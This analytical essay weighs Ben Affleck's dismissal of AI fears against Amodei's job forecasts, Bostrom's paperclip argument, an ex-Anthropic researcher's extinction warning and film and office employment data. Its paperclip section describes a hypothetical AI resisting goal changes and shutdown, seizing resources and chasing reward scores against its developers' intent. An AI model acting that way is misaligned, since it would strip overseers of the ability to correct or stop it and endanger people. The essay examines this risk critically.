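Affleck expressed similar views to investors in 2024, before Netflix paid him anything. But he already owned the company he later sold to Netflix, so the timing doesn't show whether his views came from conviction or financial interest. The only earlier reaction to AI he has described is fear.

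Affleck most likely believed in the tools before he made money from them. The people who start companies to sell a technology are the ones who expect it to be useful, which may also explain Cameron's seat on the board of Stability AI. This is a good reason to think Affleck is sincere, but a much weaker reason to think he is right, because most founders of failed companies were sincere too.

He has changed how he talks about jobs, though. He spoke openly to investors in 2024, and again on Rogan's podcast, about AI doing away with visual effects work. At Screentime, speaking to the entertainment business as an adviser to Netflix, he said films using AI were employing more people.

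He may have learned something in between, perhaps from making *Animals*. He may also have emphasised savings to investors and jobs to people in film, which he could have done without lying to either group.

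## The forecasts he dismissed and the people who make them

"Half of white-collar jobs" is a loose version of a forecast that the head of a leading AI company made in 2025. "We're paperclips" comes from an essay that a philosopher published in 2003.

### Half of entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, lists technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields he had in mind. The forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to say it has failed.

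Affleck's version of Amodei's forecast leaves out "entry-level". In an office of 100 people, 20 of them in junior posts, Amodei's forecast would remove ten jobs and Affleck's would remove 50. But other people at Anthropic had made claims closer to Affleck's version. Fortune (2025) quoted one of the company's researchers saying that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. A colleague, Trenton Bricken, expected this to happen within five years.

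Amodei explained his reasoning in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on his website. He begins with farming to show how workers normally adapt to new machines. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Better ploughs made each farmer more productive, and then threshing machines took over whole parts of the job. Farmers still did well, because a farmer left with only a tenth of the old work could do ten times as much of it. Farm employment collapsed only once machines did nearly all the work, and by then people could move to factories and later to offices.

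Amodei accepts that AI might follow the same path but would "bet pretty strongly against it". One reason is how fast AI is improving. In about two years, models went from struggling to finish a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers. He concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful, since workers could still adapt in the end.

His argument about the breadth of AI's abilities is more worrying. A displaced farmhand could take a factory job because the threshing machine couldn't do factory work. A graduate who can't find a junior job in finance would normally try consulting or law, which need similar general abilities, but AI is getting better at all three at once. It would probably also be good at whatever new office jobs the economy created. Retraining wouldn't help much if AI outperformed people in every job they might train for. Amodei adds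 that AI tends to match weaker workers before stronger ones, as it did in programming.

He also thinks developers will close the gaps that usually keep people employed. A machine that makes widgets may still need someone to load it, but when AI falls short at a task, its developers can collect examples of the task and train the next model on them. Early image generators, for instance, drew hands with too many fingers, and many people wrongly took this for a permanent limitation.

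This argument depends mostly on AI's breadth and on developers closing the gaps in its abilities. People who keep even a tenth of each job may get by, as farmers did for generations, but they won't if developers keep shrinking that tenth. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is less worried about this than Amodei. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and had seen no significant effect on the US labour market by July.

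Amodei has also answered Affleck's best general point, that people adopt new technology slowly. He agrees that some businesses will take years. He expects AI to be technically capable of most or all jobs in much less than five years, but says he allowed up to five for it to replace half of entry-level jobs because employers will lag behind. He thinks slow adoption will only postpone the job losses, partly because start-ups that use AI from the beginning can take customers from companies that don't.

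All of this assumes that AI keeps improving quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if it does, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He says this is "not certain" but points to a decade of steady progress. Here he disagrees most directly with Affleck, who told Rogan the same month that progress was flattening.

### How the forecast has changed

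By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he brought up the Jevons paradox while sharing a stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper legal work might likewise attract so many new clients that law firms need as many lawyers as before.

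Whether that happens depends on demand. Suppose ten lawyers draft 100 contracts a month, and AI does 90% of the work on each. The ten lawyers can then draft 1,000 a month. If customers want ten times as many contracts at the lower price, all ten keep their jobs. If demand only triples, three lawyers can do all the work. Amodei himself warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption" before the economy adjusts.

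A month later he was gloomier again, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". This is in one way more pessimistic than the 2025 forecast, which didn't say how long the losses would last, but it gives no number. *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), which Anthropic released with the essay, says of displacement that "we cannot say how much".

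In September, Anthropic described how the US job market might change under three levels of AI disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) put the headline figure at one in five within four years. That would be 20 jobs in the office of 100 people, more than Amodei's original forecast implied but less than half of what Affleck described a week later. A scenario is also a weaker claim than a forecast, because it only describes what would happen if AI developed in a certain way.

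In the latest report of his view, from 25 November, Amodei warns that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*). This may be the old forecast in softer words. Still, since 2025 Amodei and his company have become noticeably more careful about the size of the loss, while continuing to warn that it could be serious.

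### The paperclip machine

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described the paperclip machine in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) and developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than the best people in practically every field.

Suppose a factory's owners give such a system one harmless-sounding goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thought even a brilliant machine wouldn't drop this goal for a worthier one, because he treated intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. A chess program, for example, still plays to win however good it gets.

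At first the system would cut waste and get a better price for steel, as any good manager would. But more money, factories and computers would all mean more paperclips, and a goal of "as many as possible" has no stopping point. Setting a limit doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the 2014 book, Bostrom considers asking for a million paperclips instead. The system could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it would always have some use for extra resources, if only to check again.

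The system would also have reasons to stay switched on and to keep its goal, since it can't make paperclips when it is off and won't make many if its owners give it a different goal. Bostrom therefore expected it to "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". It wouldn't need to fear death or enjoy power to do this. A system with the goal of curing a disease or calculating the digits of pi would have the same reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any task. This is called instrumental convergence.

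People are a problem for the machine because they use land, metal and electricity that could be used to make paperclips, and because they may try to turn it off. In Bostrom's story, it converts first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". It does this without malice, just as a developer can drain a marsh to build a car park without wishing the frogs any harm.

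The obvious objection is that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would realise that nobody wanted this. That objection is stronger now than in 2003, when Bostrom imagined programmers writing a goal into a machine by hand. Today's chatbots learn from human writing, and they can recognise that a factory owner who asks for more paperclips doesn't want to be killed to make them.

Bostrom replied that understanding what people meant is different from caring about it. A tax adviser may know what a law was for and still exploit a loophole in it. Something similar could happen with modern AI, because developers train it partly by rewarding answers and actions that score well. A system that learned to pursue high scores could know what its developers wanted and still do something else.

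With this reply, the argument still works as a warning about what could happen, but it doesn't show that the disaster will happen. The machine in the story pursues one goal without limit and can overpower anyone who tries to stop it. A system with many competing aims, or one that had learned to defer to people, might never behave that way. The thought experiment also gives no probability or date, so anyone who says that AI may kill everyone by 2030 needs evidence about how fast the technology is advancing and how well its developers can control it.

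### Who is warning now

The warning in the news that September came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on the 8th that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). The opening sentence of Fore's article about Affleck links to Fortune's coverage of Coxon as an example of the fears Affleck was rejecting.

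Coxon's best-known statement, quoted in Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), is that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed, and some current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) adds that some experts at the leading AI companies privately put the risk of extinction within a decade at 10% or more. The builders' sincere belief is a reason to look into the danger, though they could all be making the same mistake.

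He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that can design more capable versions of itself. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* (2026) quotes him saying that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. A few weeks later, Affleck used the same film to make the opposite point, telling GQ that AI wasn't going to "turn on Skynet".

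Much of the criticism of Coxon was about what to do next. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had failed to say how anyone should respond. That omission makes his warning less useful, but it doesn't affect whether he is right. According to Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts thought the recorded incidents with AI systems were a reason for tighter oversight, not panic.

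Damon's remark that month was a response to Coxon's warning, which a TMZ photographer asked him about at Los Angeles airport on 10 September. TMZ quotes Damon calling it "a big thing to worry about", and sums up his solution as getting the robots in line. The same article repeats Senator Ted Cruz's recollection that Elon Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at up to 20%. These remarks are very weak evidence about the risk, but they show how common such talk had become by the time Affleck went on stage.

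Affleck thinks the fear goes away once people "actually see what it is". It didn't for Coxon, who had worked on the models, or for the film-maker Daniel Roher, who interviewed leading AI executives and researchers for a documentary. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) quotes Roher saying afterwards, "I'm really scared". Neither man is typical, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic or make a documentary about it.

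### Who gains from the fear

AI companies can profit from alarming forecasts, as Affleck suggested in January when he linked talk of vanishing jobs to their valuations. Amodei gave his 2025 interview to Axios after a day on stage promoting the abilities of his company's new model. Employers can also read a warning that AI will replace junior staff as a sign of how much they could save. If a million junior office workers earn $60,000 each, replacing half of them would save employers $30 billion a year in wages, and investors would expect AI companies to collect some of it. Quartz said Amodei's January essay also read partly as "a positioning statement".

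A warning that AI could cause human extinction is a much worse advertisement. It suggests that the product is powerful, and it may help a company that wants to seem more responsible than its rivals. But a business that buys software to handle invoices has no reason to prefer a product that could be deadly.

The companies might also benefit from the rules that frightened politicians write. In November, Amodei outlined legislation for the companies with the most advanced models, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means an industry has bent regulation to its advantage. If testing cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while a start-up with $40 million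 would spend half.

Amodei's more detailed proposal from June would avoid the worst of this, because it applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Most start-ups never get near that threshold. The proposal could still protect the few companies above the threshold from a well-funded newcomer, so Sacks has a point. But it would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which is a serious risk to take for an advantage over smaller competitors.

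Other critics agree that someone is manufacturing the fear but disagree about who and why. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), from the left, describes extinction as the AI industry's sales pitch and says the hype protects the industry by misdirecting opposition and regulation. On the right, Bolt (2026), in *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, attributes the fear to the industry's opponents, blaming undisclosed funding ties for an "anti-AI panic" and a push for new regulations. Different groups can exploit the same fear, but calling it propaganda explains little without identifying who is behind it.

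### What the charge leaves out

If fear were simply good for business, more AI companies would spread it. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is spending heavily on AI, instead published a 6,500-word essay praising the technology. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, quotes him as saying it is "surprising" that so many developers talk of doom. Wilkins also notes that investors must now consider what public hatred of AI could cost them, particularly when local people oppose data centres. Frightening the public is risky for the industry because it needs permission to build so many data centres.

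Amodei has also proposed things that would cost his company money. In 2025 he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from each use of an AI model, which he said was "obviously" not in his economic interest. Sceptics can fairly answer that a tax Congress may never pass is easy to propose. They can say the same of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He mentioned there that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. A general slowdown would hold back his rivals as well as Anthropic, which a company near the front might not mind.

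The employees are harder to dismiss as propagandists. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research behind the next generation of AI. They did not ask for an immediate halt. Many people at such companies own shares in them, so a slowdown could cost the signatories money. Signing a letter takes little courage when 1,100 colleagues do it too, but it is an unlikely way to raise the share price. Coxon went further by giving up his job and saying that neither of his former employers was "acting responsibly".

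Academics with nothing to sell have given similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto did much of the research on which modern AI depends, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. That year both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed it. The statement may have suited their companies, but that doesn't explain why Bengio and Hinton agreed with it.

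Researchers who don't usually make the news have also given forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late-2023 survey on the long-term effects of AI, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The survey is now three years old, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Still, the 5% estimate is much less alarming than Coxon's view, and much higher than Affleck's "that's not going to happen" implies.

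Some outsiders even think that the companies are playing the danger down. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticised Amodei's September essay for not going far enough. Amodei had opened his January essay by asking people to avoid "doomerism", meaning treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. Affleck might well agree, but he also dismissed the sensible voices.

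### Why motive doesn't settle it

Critics can explain almost anything Amodei says by guessing at his motives. They could call his prediction of a white-collar bloodbath advertising. When he sounded more optimistic in May 2026, Lichtenberg suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or the alarming talk had become politically damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The second explanation may be true. But if both alarm and reassurance count as signs of self-interest, readers can't use his self-interest to decide which is correct.

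Amodei's financial interest matters more for some of his claims than for others. Axios printed no calculation behind his 50% figure, and his essay explains why job losses might be large and lasting, not why they should be that high. Anyone who accepts the figure is relying on his judgement, and it makes sense to trust that less because he sells AI. But readers can check the history behind his comparison with farming and decide for themselves whether AI breaks the pattern. Bostrom's argument would be just as strong or weak if an AI company had paid for it.

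Most Americans share at least some of the fear that Affleck called propaganda. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). "Somewhat concerned" can mean only slight concern, and people might have answered differently in a month when Coxon wasn't on the news. The poll also can't measure the danger itself, since most respondents know about it only from what others have told them.

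## Whether AI has cost jobs on film productions

Affleck's remark about film crews should be the easiest of his claims to check because it concerns current work, but he gave no figures. Fore cited 49,000 lost jobs in response, but that number is poor evidence about AI. Netflix's own statements and interviews with people in visual effects are more useful. They suggest that AI has replaced some paid post-production work and created some, but nobody has shown whether it has replaced more than it has created.

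Even good data on crew sizes wouldn't show whether AI has cost jobs, because crews can grow while studios make fewer films and employ fewer people overall. Total employment can also rise while crews shrink. Suppose studios make 100 films with 200 people each. If AI reduces each crew to 180 and the studios spend the savings on 15 extra films, crews are 10% smaller, but total employment rises from 20,000 to 20,700. Affleck hoped for something like this in 2024, when he told investors that studios should make more shows.

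### Where the 49,000 jobs went

Fore's figure matches *Picture this*, an article the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in April 2026. Employment in US film and video production fell by 48,800 jobs, or 21%, from 234,000 in February 2016 to 185,200 in February 2026.

The percentage depends heavily on which months are compared. The February 2026 figure is preliminary and 15,000 lower than January's, so ending the comparison a month earlier would have reduced the fall to 14%. Starting it at the October 2022 peak would have raised the fall to 36%.

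| Month | Jobs in US film and video production | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2016 | 234,000 | Start of the comparison |
| February 2020 | 244,800 | Just before the pandemic |
| May 2020 | 135,800 | Pandemic low |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak of the streaming boom |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Just before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors still on strike |
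| February 2024 | 232,800 | Highest point after the strikes |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | No strike |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | End of the comparison (preliminary) |

Streaming services drove much of the boom and then much of the decline. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of AI and creative work in California, describes how the services raced to make new shows, lost a lot of money because subscriptions didn't cover the costs, and then cut their production budgets.

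AI came too late to explain much of the fall in jobs. The industry lost 103,900 jobs between the peak and February 2026, and 37,300 of those were gone by April 2023, before the strikes. OpenAI first showed its video generator, Sora, to the public in February 2024.

The industry lost 36,000 jobs over nine months in 2024 without a strike, so AI is a more plausible cause of those losses than of losses during a strike. But Netflix didn't put AI-generated footage into a finished series until 2025. Over the 15 months to February 2026, while the tools were improving and spreading, the industry lost jobs much more slowly, shedding another 11,600. If AI were the main cause, the losses should have sped up. AI could still have held back a recovery, which monthly job counts can't rule out.

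The more recent figures cover a wider group that includes cinemas and music recording. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, this group had 330,400 jobs in July 2026 and 328,400 in October. Its unemployment rate rose from 10.7% in September to 19.3% in October, but that rate comes from a survey of households, few of which can include a film worker. The job count, which is collected separately, rose slightly in the same month.

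Other events can also change these statistics in the way automation would. Output per hour in the same group rose by 21% in 2023. The strikes that year are a more likely explanation than software replacing people, because studios kept selling finished films while writers and actors were off work.

### The workers it leaves out

The 49,000 figure in Fore's article also excludes many of the people whose work AI is most likely to affect. Affleck and Netflix both say that film-makers use AI mostly in post-production, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts specialist post-production companies separately from production companies. Layoffs at a specialist effects company would therefore not change the figure.

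Many effects artists, like the ones in Singapore whom Affleck mentioned to Rogan, work outside the United States, so American payroll data would not show their job losses.

Job counts also don't show cuts in the work each job provides, like the day's pay the crew lost in the earlier kitchen door example. *Employment for Information*, a yearly index in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, covers film and video and includes the self-employed. It fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025. FRED's *Hours Worked for Information* fell by a total of 28% over the same three years, with yearly drops of 15.8%, 10.7% and 4.1%.

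The average job in 2025 therefore provided about 14% fewer hours than in 2022. Both series include cinema staff, and the strikes account for much of the drop in 2023, so the decline is not evidence that AI cut anyone's hours. But Affleck counted only the number of people employed, which can miss a loss of work this large.

### Netflix's 300 titles

Netflix has published more about where it uses AI than Affleck has. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated 16 July, says its creative partners had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles so far that year, mostly in post-production. The number is hard to interpret because a title presumably counts whether AI cleaned up one background or produced a whole battle. The letter gives no crew sizes or hours.

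Netflix says that without AI, some productions "would have had to leave out key shots and sequences". It names *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States, which used AI for things like larger crowds and historical battles. Shots that would otherwise have been left out take no work from anyone.

But "in some cases" implies that in other cases the productions would have made the shots anyway. The letter also says that AI delivers better work faster and "at a lower cost than traditional methods". On shots that would have been made anyway, much of the saving probably comes from spending less on wages.

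A year earlier, Sarandos had made both arguments about a sequence in the Argentine science fiction series *El Eternauta*. The sequence shows a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. The broadcasting trade show IBC reported on its website that this was the first AI-generated final footage in a Netflix original, and that Netflix's production group Eyeline Studios helped make it. Sarandos said the sequence was completed ten times faster with AI than it would have been with traditional effects tools. According to TechRadar, he also said the show could not have afforded effects on that scale without AI.

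If he was right that the production could not have afforded the old method, nobody lost a job because of the tenfold saving on *El Eternauta*. On a production that could have afforded it, the same saving would eliminate most of the work.

The overall effect depends on how common each case is. Suppose studios use AI to make 100 sequences, each taking artists 10 days instead of 100, for a total of 1,000 days of work. Without AI, the studios would have made only the sequences they could afford. If they could have afforded ten, artists would also have had 1,000 days of work, so AI made no difference to the total. If they could have afforded 30, artists would have had 3,000 days, so AI eliminated two-thirds of the work.

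If labour falls in line with cost, a tenfold saving from AI reduces effects work only if studios would have made more than one in ten of the sequences anyway. Netflix said it made 17 minutes of footage in *The American Experiment* at half the cost. With that saving, AI reduces work only if productions would have made more than half of such footage anyway. Netflix hasn't published the share, though it is in a good position to estimate it.

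Netflix also says it will probably spend the savings on more programmes. Gerut (2026) reports in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that the company's content spending rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $20 billion in 2026. The increase is consistent with that plan, but the budget also pays for live sport. Netflix makes programmes in more than 50 countries, so it could make more of them without hiring any more crew members in Los Angeles.

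Netflix cut about 1,000 jobs in October, two weeks after Affleck's interview. The cuts affected company employees, not film crews. Stout reports in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* that the company's leaders linked the changes to weak viewing in the United States. The article doesn't mention AI as a cause.

### What researchers have found

An Otis College study makes the strongest case that AI did not cause the 29.6% fall in California's film, television and sound jobs since late 2022. Its researchers, Patrick Adler and Taner Osman, used three published measures to rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do. The quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, who are much less exposed, had lost them. The industries where California had done worst compared with the rest of the country were also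 not the ones where AI was most relevant.

This is good evidence that AI has not emptied California's studios, but it is weaker evidence about visual effects. At least one of the measures concerns language models, which write text and code, and the exposed group includes software developers. Tech companies provide a quarter of the state's creative jobs, so hiring of programmers could easily hide losses among people who composite film shots.

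The study also went out of date quickly. It said in April, based on a letter to shareholders from earlier in the year, that Netflix was using AI mainly for advertising and merchandising, not for making programmes. Netflix announced the 300 titles three months later.

Adler and Osman's team also interviewed more than 20 creative professionals, including editors, animators and effects artists, between late 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees said AI was reliable at laborious tasks with a clear right answer, such as removing wires, logging footage and rotoscoping (tracing around a moving figure frame by frame). According to the study, none of them described AI as having replaced a whole role. Yet it quotes a video editor whose employer no longer had "a budget for an assistant editor" but was enthusiastic about AI tools. That sounds like a lost role, even if no one was fired.

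Affleck's best support comes from another interview, in which the owner of an effects company described an expensive television production where 15 artists sat at workstations "fixing the AI". Their wages cancelled out whatever the technology had saved. The producers in such a case could truthfully say that AI had added people to their crew. They would also have a strong reason not to work that way again, so those jobs may last only until the tools improve.

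Effects artists elsewhere described similar limits. For *The limits of disruption*, Narayan, Nairn and colleagues interviewed 12 people with credits on Hollywood productions and analysed 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. They found that artists valued AI mostly for trying out ideas, quick mock-ups and some technical tasks, but seldom used it for finished shots because it was hard to control and raised questions about copyright.

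This small sample probably leaves out the people doing worst. Narayan and colleagues had trouble recruiting because many of the artists they approached were frustrated with the state of the industry and thought their frustration would bias their answers. All 12 participants had work, whether freelance, at a studio or as a studio's owner. Their answers can help explain how working artists use AI, but not how many artists have left the industry. The news articles also predate Netflix's 300 titles by a year.

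The economics writer Joseph Politano is more willing to suspect AI. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), published three days before Affleck's interview, he calculates that film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of the total. He thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every branch of digital art and media is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing.

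That pattern would also appear if audiences were moving from television to YouTube, and Politano acknowledges that they are. He lists consolidation in Hollywood and production moving abroad as other causes, and says media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of AI, partly to protect their copyrights. His best point is that films and shows are losing viewers to videos that people increasingly make with AI. Film workers could therefore lose their jobs because of AI even if no film used it, and counting film crews would not show that AI was the cause.

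There is less evidence about animation. The human resources publication People Matters reports that Los Angeles County lost 6,700 film and sound jobs in the year to May 2026. It also says industry professionals claim that AI is replacing whole layers of animation work, including storyboards and clean-up, with some creators saving up to 90%. The job figure comes from state data, but it covers the whole sector, so it can't confirm the claims about animation.

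Effects and animation companies have also had plenty of trouble unrelated to AI. VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026) lists the pandemic, the strikes and the collapse of Technicolor, a major effects company.

### A forecast that has come due

In January 2024 the research firm CVL Economics published a survey of entertainment executives and managers, co-commissioned by the Animation Guild, a union. According to the news report *Hollywood Jobs Most At-Risk From AI*, a third of the respondents predicted that the entertainment industry would lose more than 20% of its jobs, or about 118,500, by 2026.

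The forecast, made by a minority of the executives, looks almost right for film and video production, where employment fell by just under 20%, from 230,200 in January 2024 to 185,200 in February 2026. But the executives were asked about AI, which probably wasn't the main cause. About two-thirds of the fall came during 2024, before Netflix had shown any AI-generated footage in its own series. The forecast also covered all of entertainment, and cinemas lost only about 1% of their jobs over the same period.

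They seem to have been less accurate about which jobs would go. Roughly a third expected AI to displace sound editors, 3D modellers and sound mixers within three years. Creative Bloq expressed surprise at the time that 3D modelling ranked so high, because AI was still fairly poor at it. Two years later, Otis College's interviewees said AI was reliable mostly at other tasks, such as wire removal and rotoscoping. Entertainment workers' own predictions were too vague to mark right or wrong. In a 2024 HarrisX survey reported by Cartoon Brew, 55% of them expected a "major impact" on animators within two years, and 50% expected visual effects artists to be heavily affected.

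In the CVL survey, 75% of respondents said generative AI had already supported the "elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs" in their division (Animation Magazine, 2024). Executives should know this better than almost anyone, and the finding is hard to reconcile with Otis College's view that AI replaces tasks rather than workers. But the wording would also cover a manager who merged two posts after buying some software, and many divisions could each have lost a job or two without much effect on the total number of jobs. Most respondents also said AI had led to new job titles, which fits what Affleck said about crews.

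### The records that would settle it

Netflix probably has most of the data outside researchers would need to judge whether AI cost jobs on the 300 titles. For each title, they would count the days of paid work in each department, including work at outside effects companies and in other countries. They could compare these totals with those for similar titles made without AI.

Comparing crew sizes on films that do and don't use AI could be misleading. Productions with ambitious effects have more use for AI and also employ more people, so films that use AI could have larger crews even if AI reduces the work on each film. This may be part of what Affleck has noticed. Researchers could instead compare each production's original plan with its final spending, which would also help show which shots the film-makers would have dropped without AI.

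Union records of hours worked would help track employment among camera crews and electricians, but much less among effects artists, who mostly don't belong to unions. For them, the best public source would be an up-to-date count of jobs at specialist post-production companies in the United States and in the countries where Hollywood sends effects work.

Affleck could start by publishing the number of days of post-production work on *Animals* and on *Air*, the drama he released in 2023. The names in the credits of *Animals* are already public, but credits don't show how long anyone worked. This would compare only two films, but it would be more than he has offered so far.

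## Whether AI is cutting white-collar jobs

The US labour market was weak in late 2026 but far from collapse. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and the number of jobs had barely changed since October. Economists have found no general loss of office jobs to AI, but they have found a growing shortfall in work for people in their early twenties, who hold many of the entry-level jobs in Amodei's forecast. They disagree about how much of that shortfall AI has caused.

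### What the totals hide

The unemployment rate fell over the year because the labour force shrank by about a million, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. The number of unemployed people fell by 913,000, but the number in work also fell, by 123,000. The bureau's separate survey of employers is more positive, with an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the year to October, then a loss of 6,000 in November.

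Nearly half of those gains were in health care, which added about 30,000 jobs a month. Total employment can therefore rise while office employment falls. If health care adds 360,000 jobs in a year and offices cut 200,000, total employment rises by 160,000, but accountants who lose their jobs can't easily move into nursing.

Employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025. That could be an early effect of AI, since finance is one of the fields Amodei named. But lenders also suffer when borrowing is expensive, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that high interest rates and inflation were making employers generally more cautious. Industry figures are also only a rough guide to office work, because banks employ security guards as well as analysts.

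The official unemployment rate for people with at least a bachelor's degree was only 2.4% in November, but it leaves out everyone under 25. Among recent graduates the rate was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. One of its authors, Erika McEntarfer, ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025.

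### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on junior jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026.

Like most researchers in this field, they first ranked occupations by "exposure", meaning how much AI might affect the work, and then compared what happened to jobs at the top and bottom. Their main ranking uses ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how easily language models could automate each task in a US database of occupations. Jobs that are mostly reading, writing and calculating tend to score high, while jobs that involve lifting and fixing score low. The researchers divided the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

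Across all ages, they found no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and about 6% in the whole sample.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

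Firms caused most of this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. These losses are easy to miss because companies don't announce layoffs when they only recruit fewer graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic that separate requests for AI to do a task from requests for help with it. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but there was no such pattern where people mostly use it as an assistant. Johnston and Makridis found something similar across sectors in 2025, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Employment rose on average in the more exposed sectors but fell where AI could directly substitute for workers.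 This pattern is what one would expect if AI were responsible, and interest rates alone don't easily explain it.

### Interest rates and degrees

The case against blaming AI is mostly about timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. SIEPR's review cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the first rate rises but before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same objection.

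Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, before and after adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
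| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

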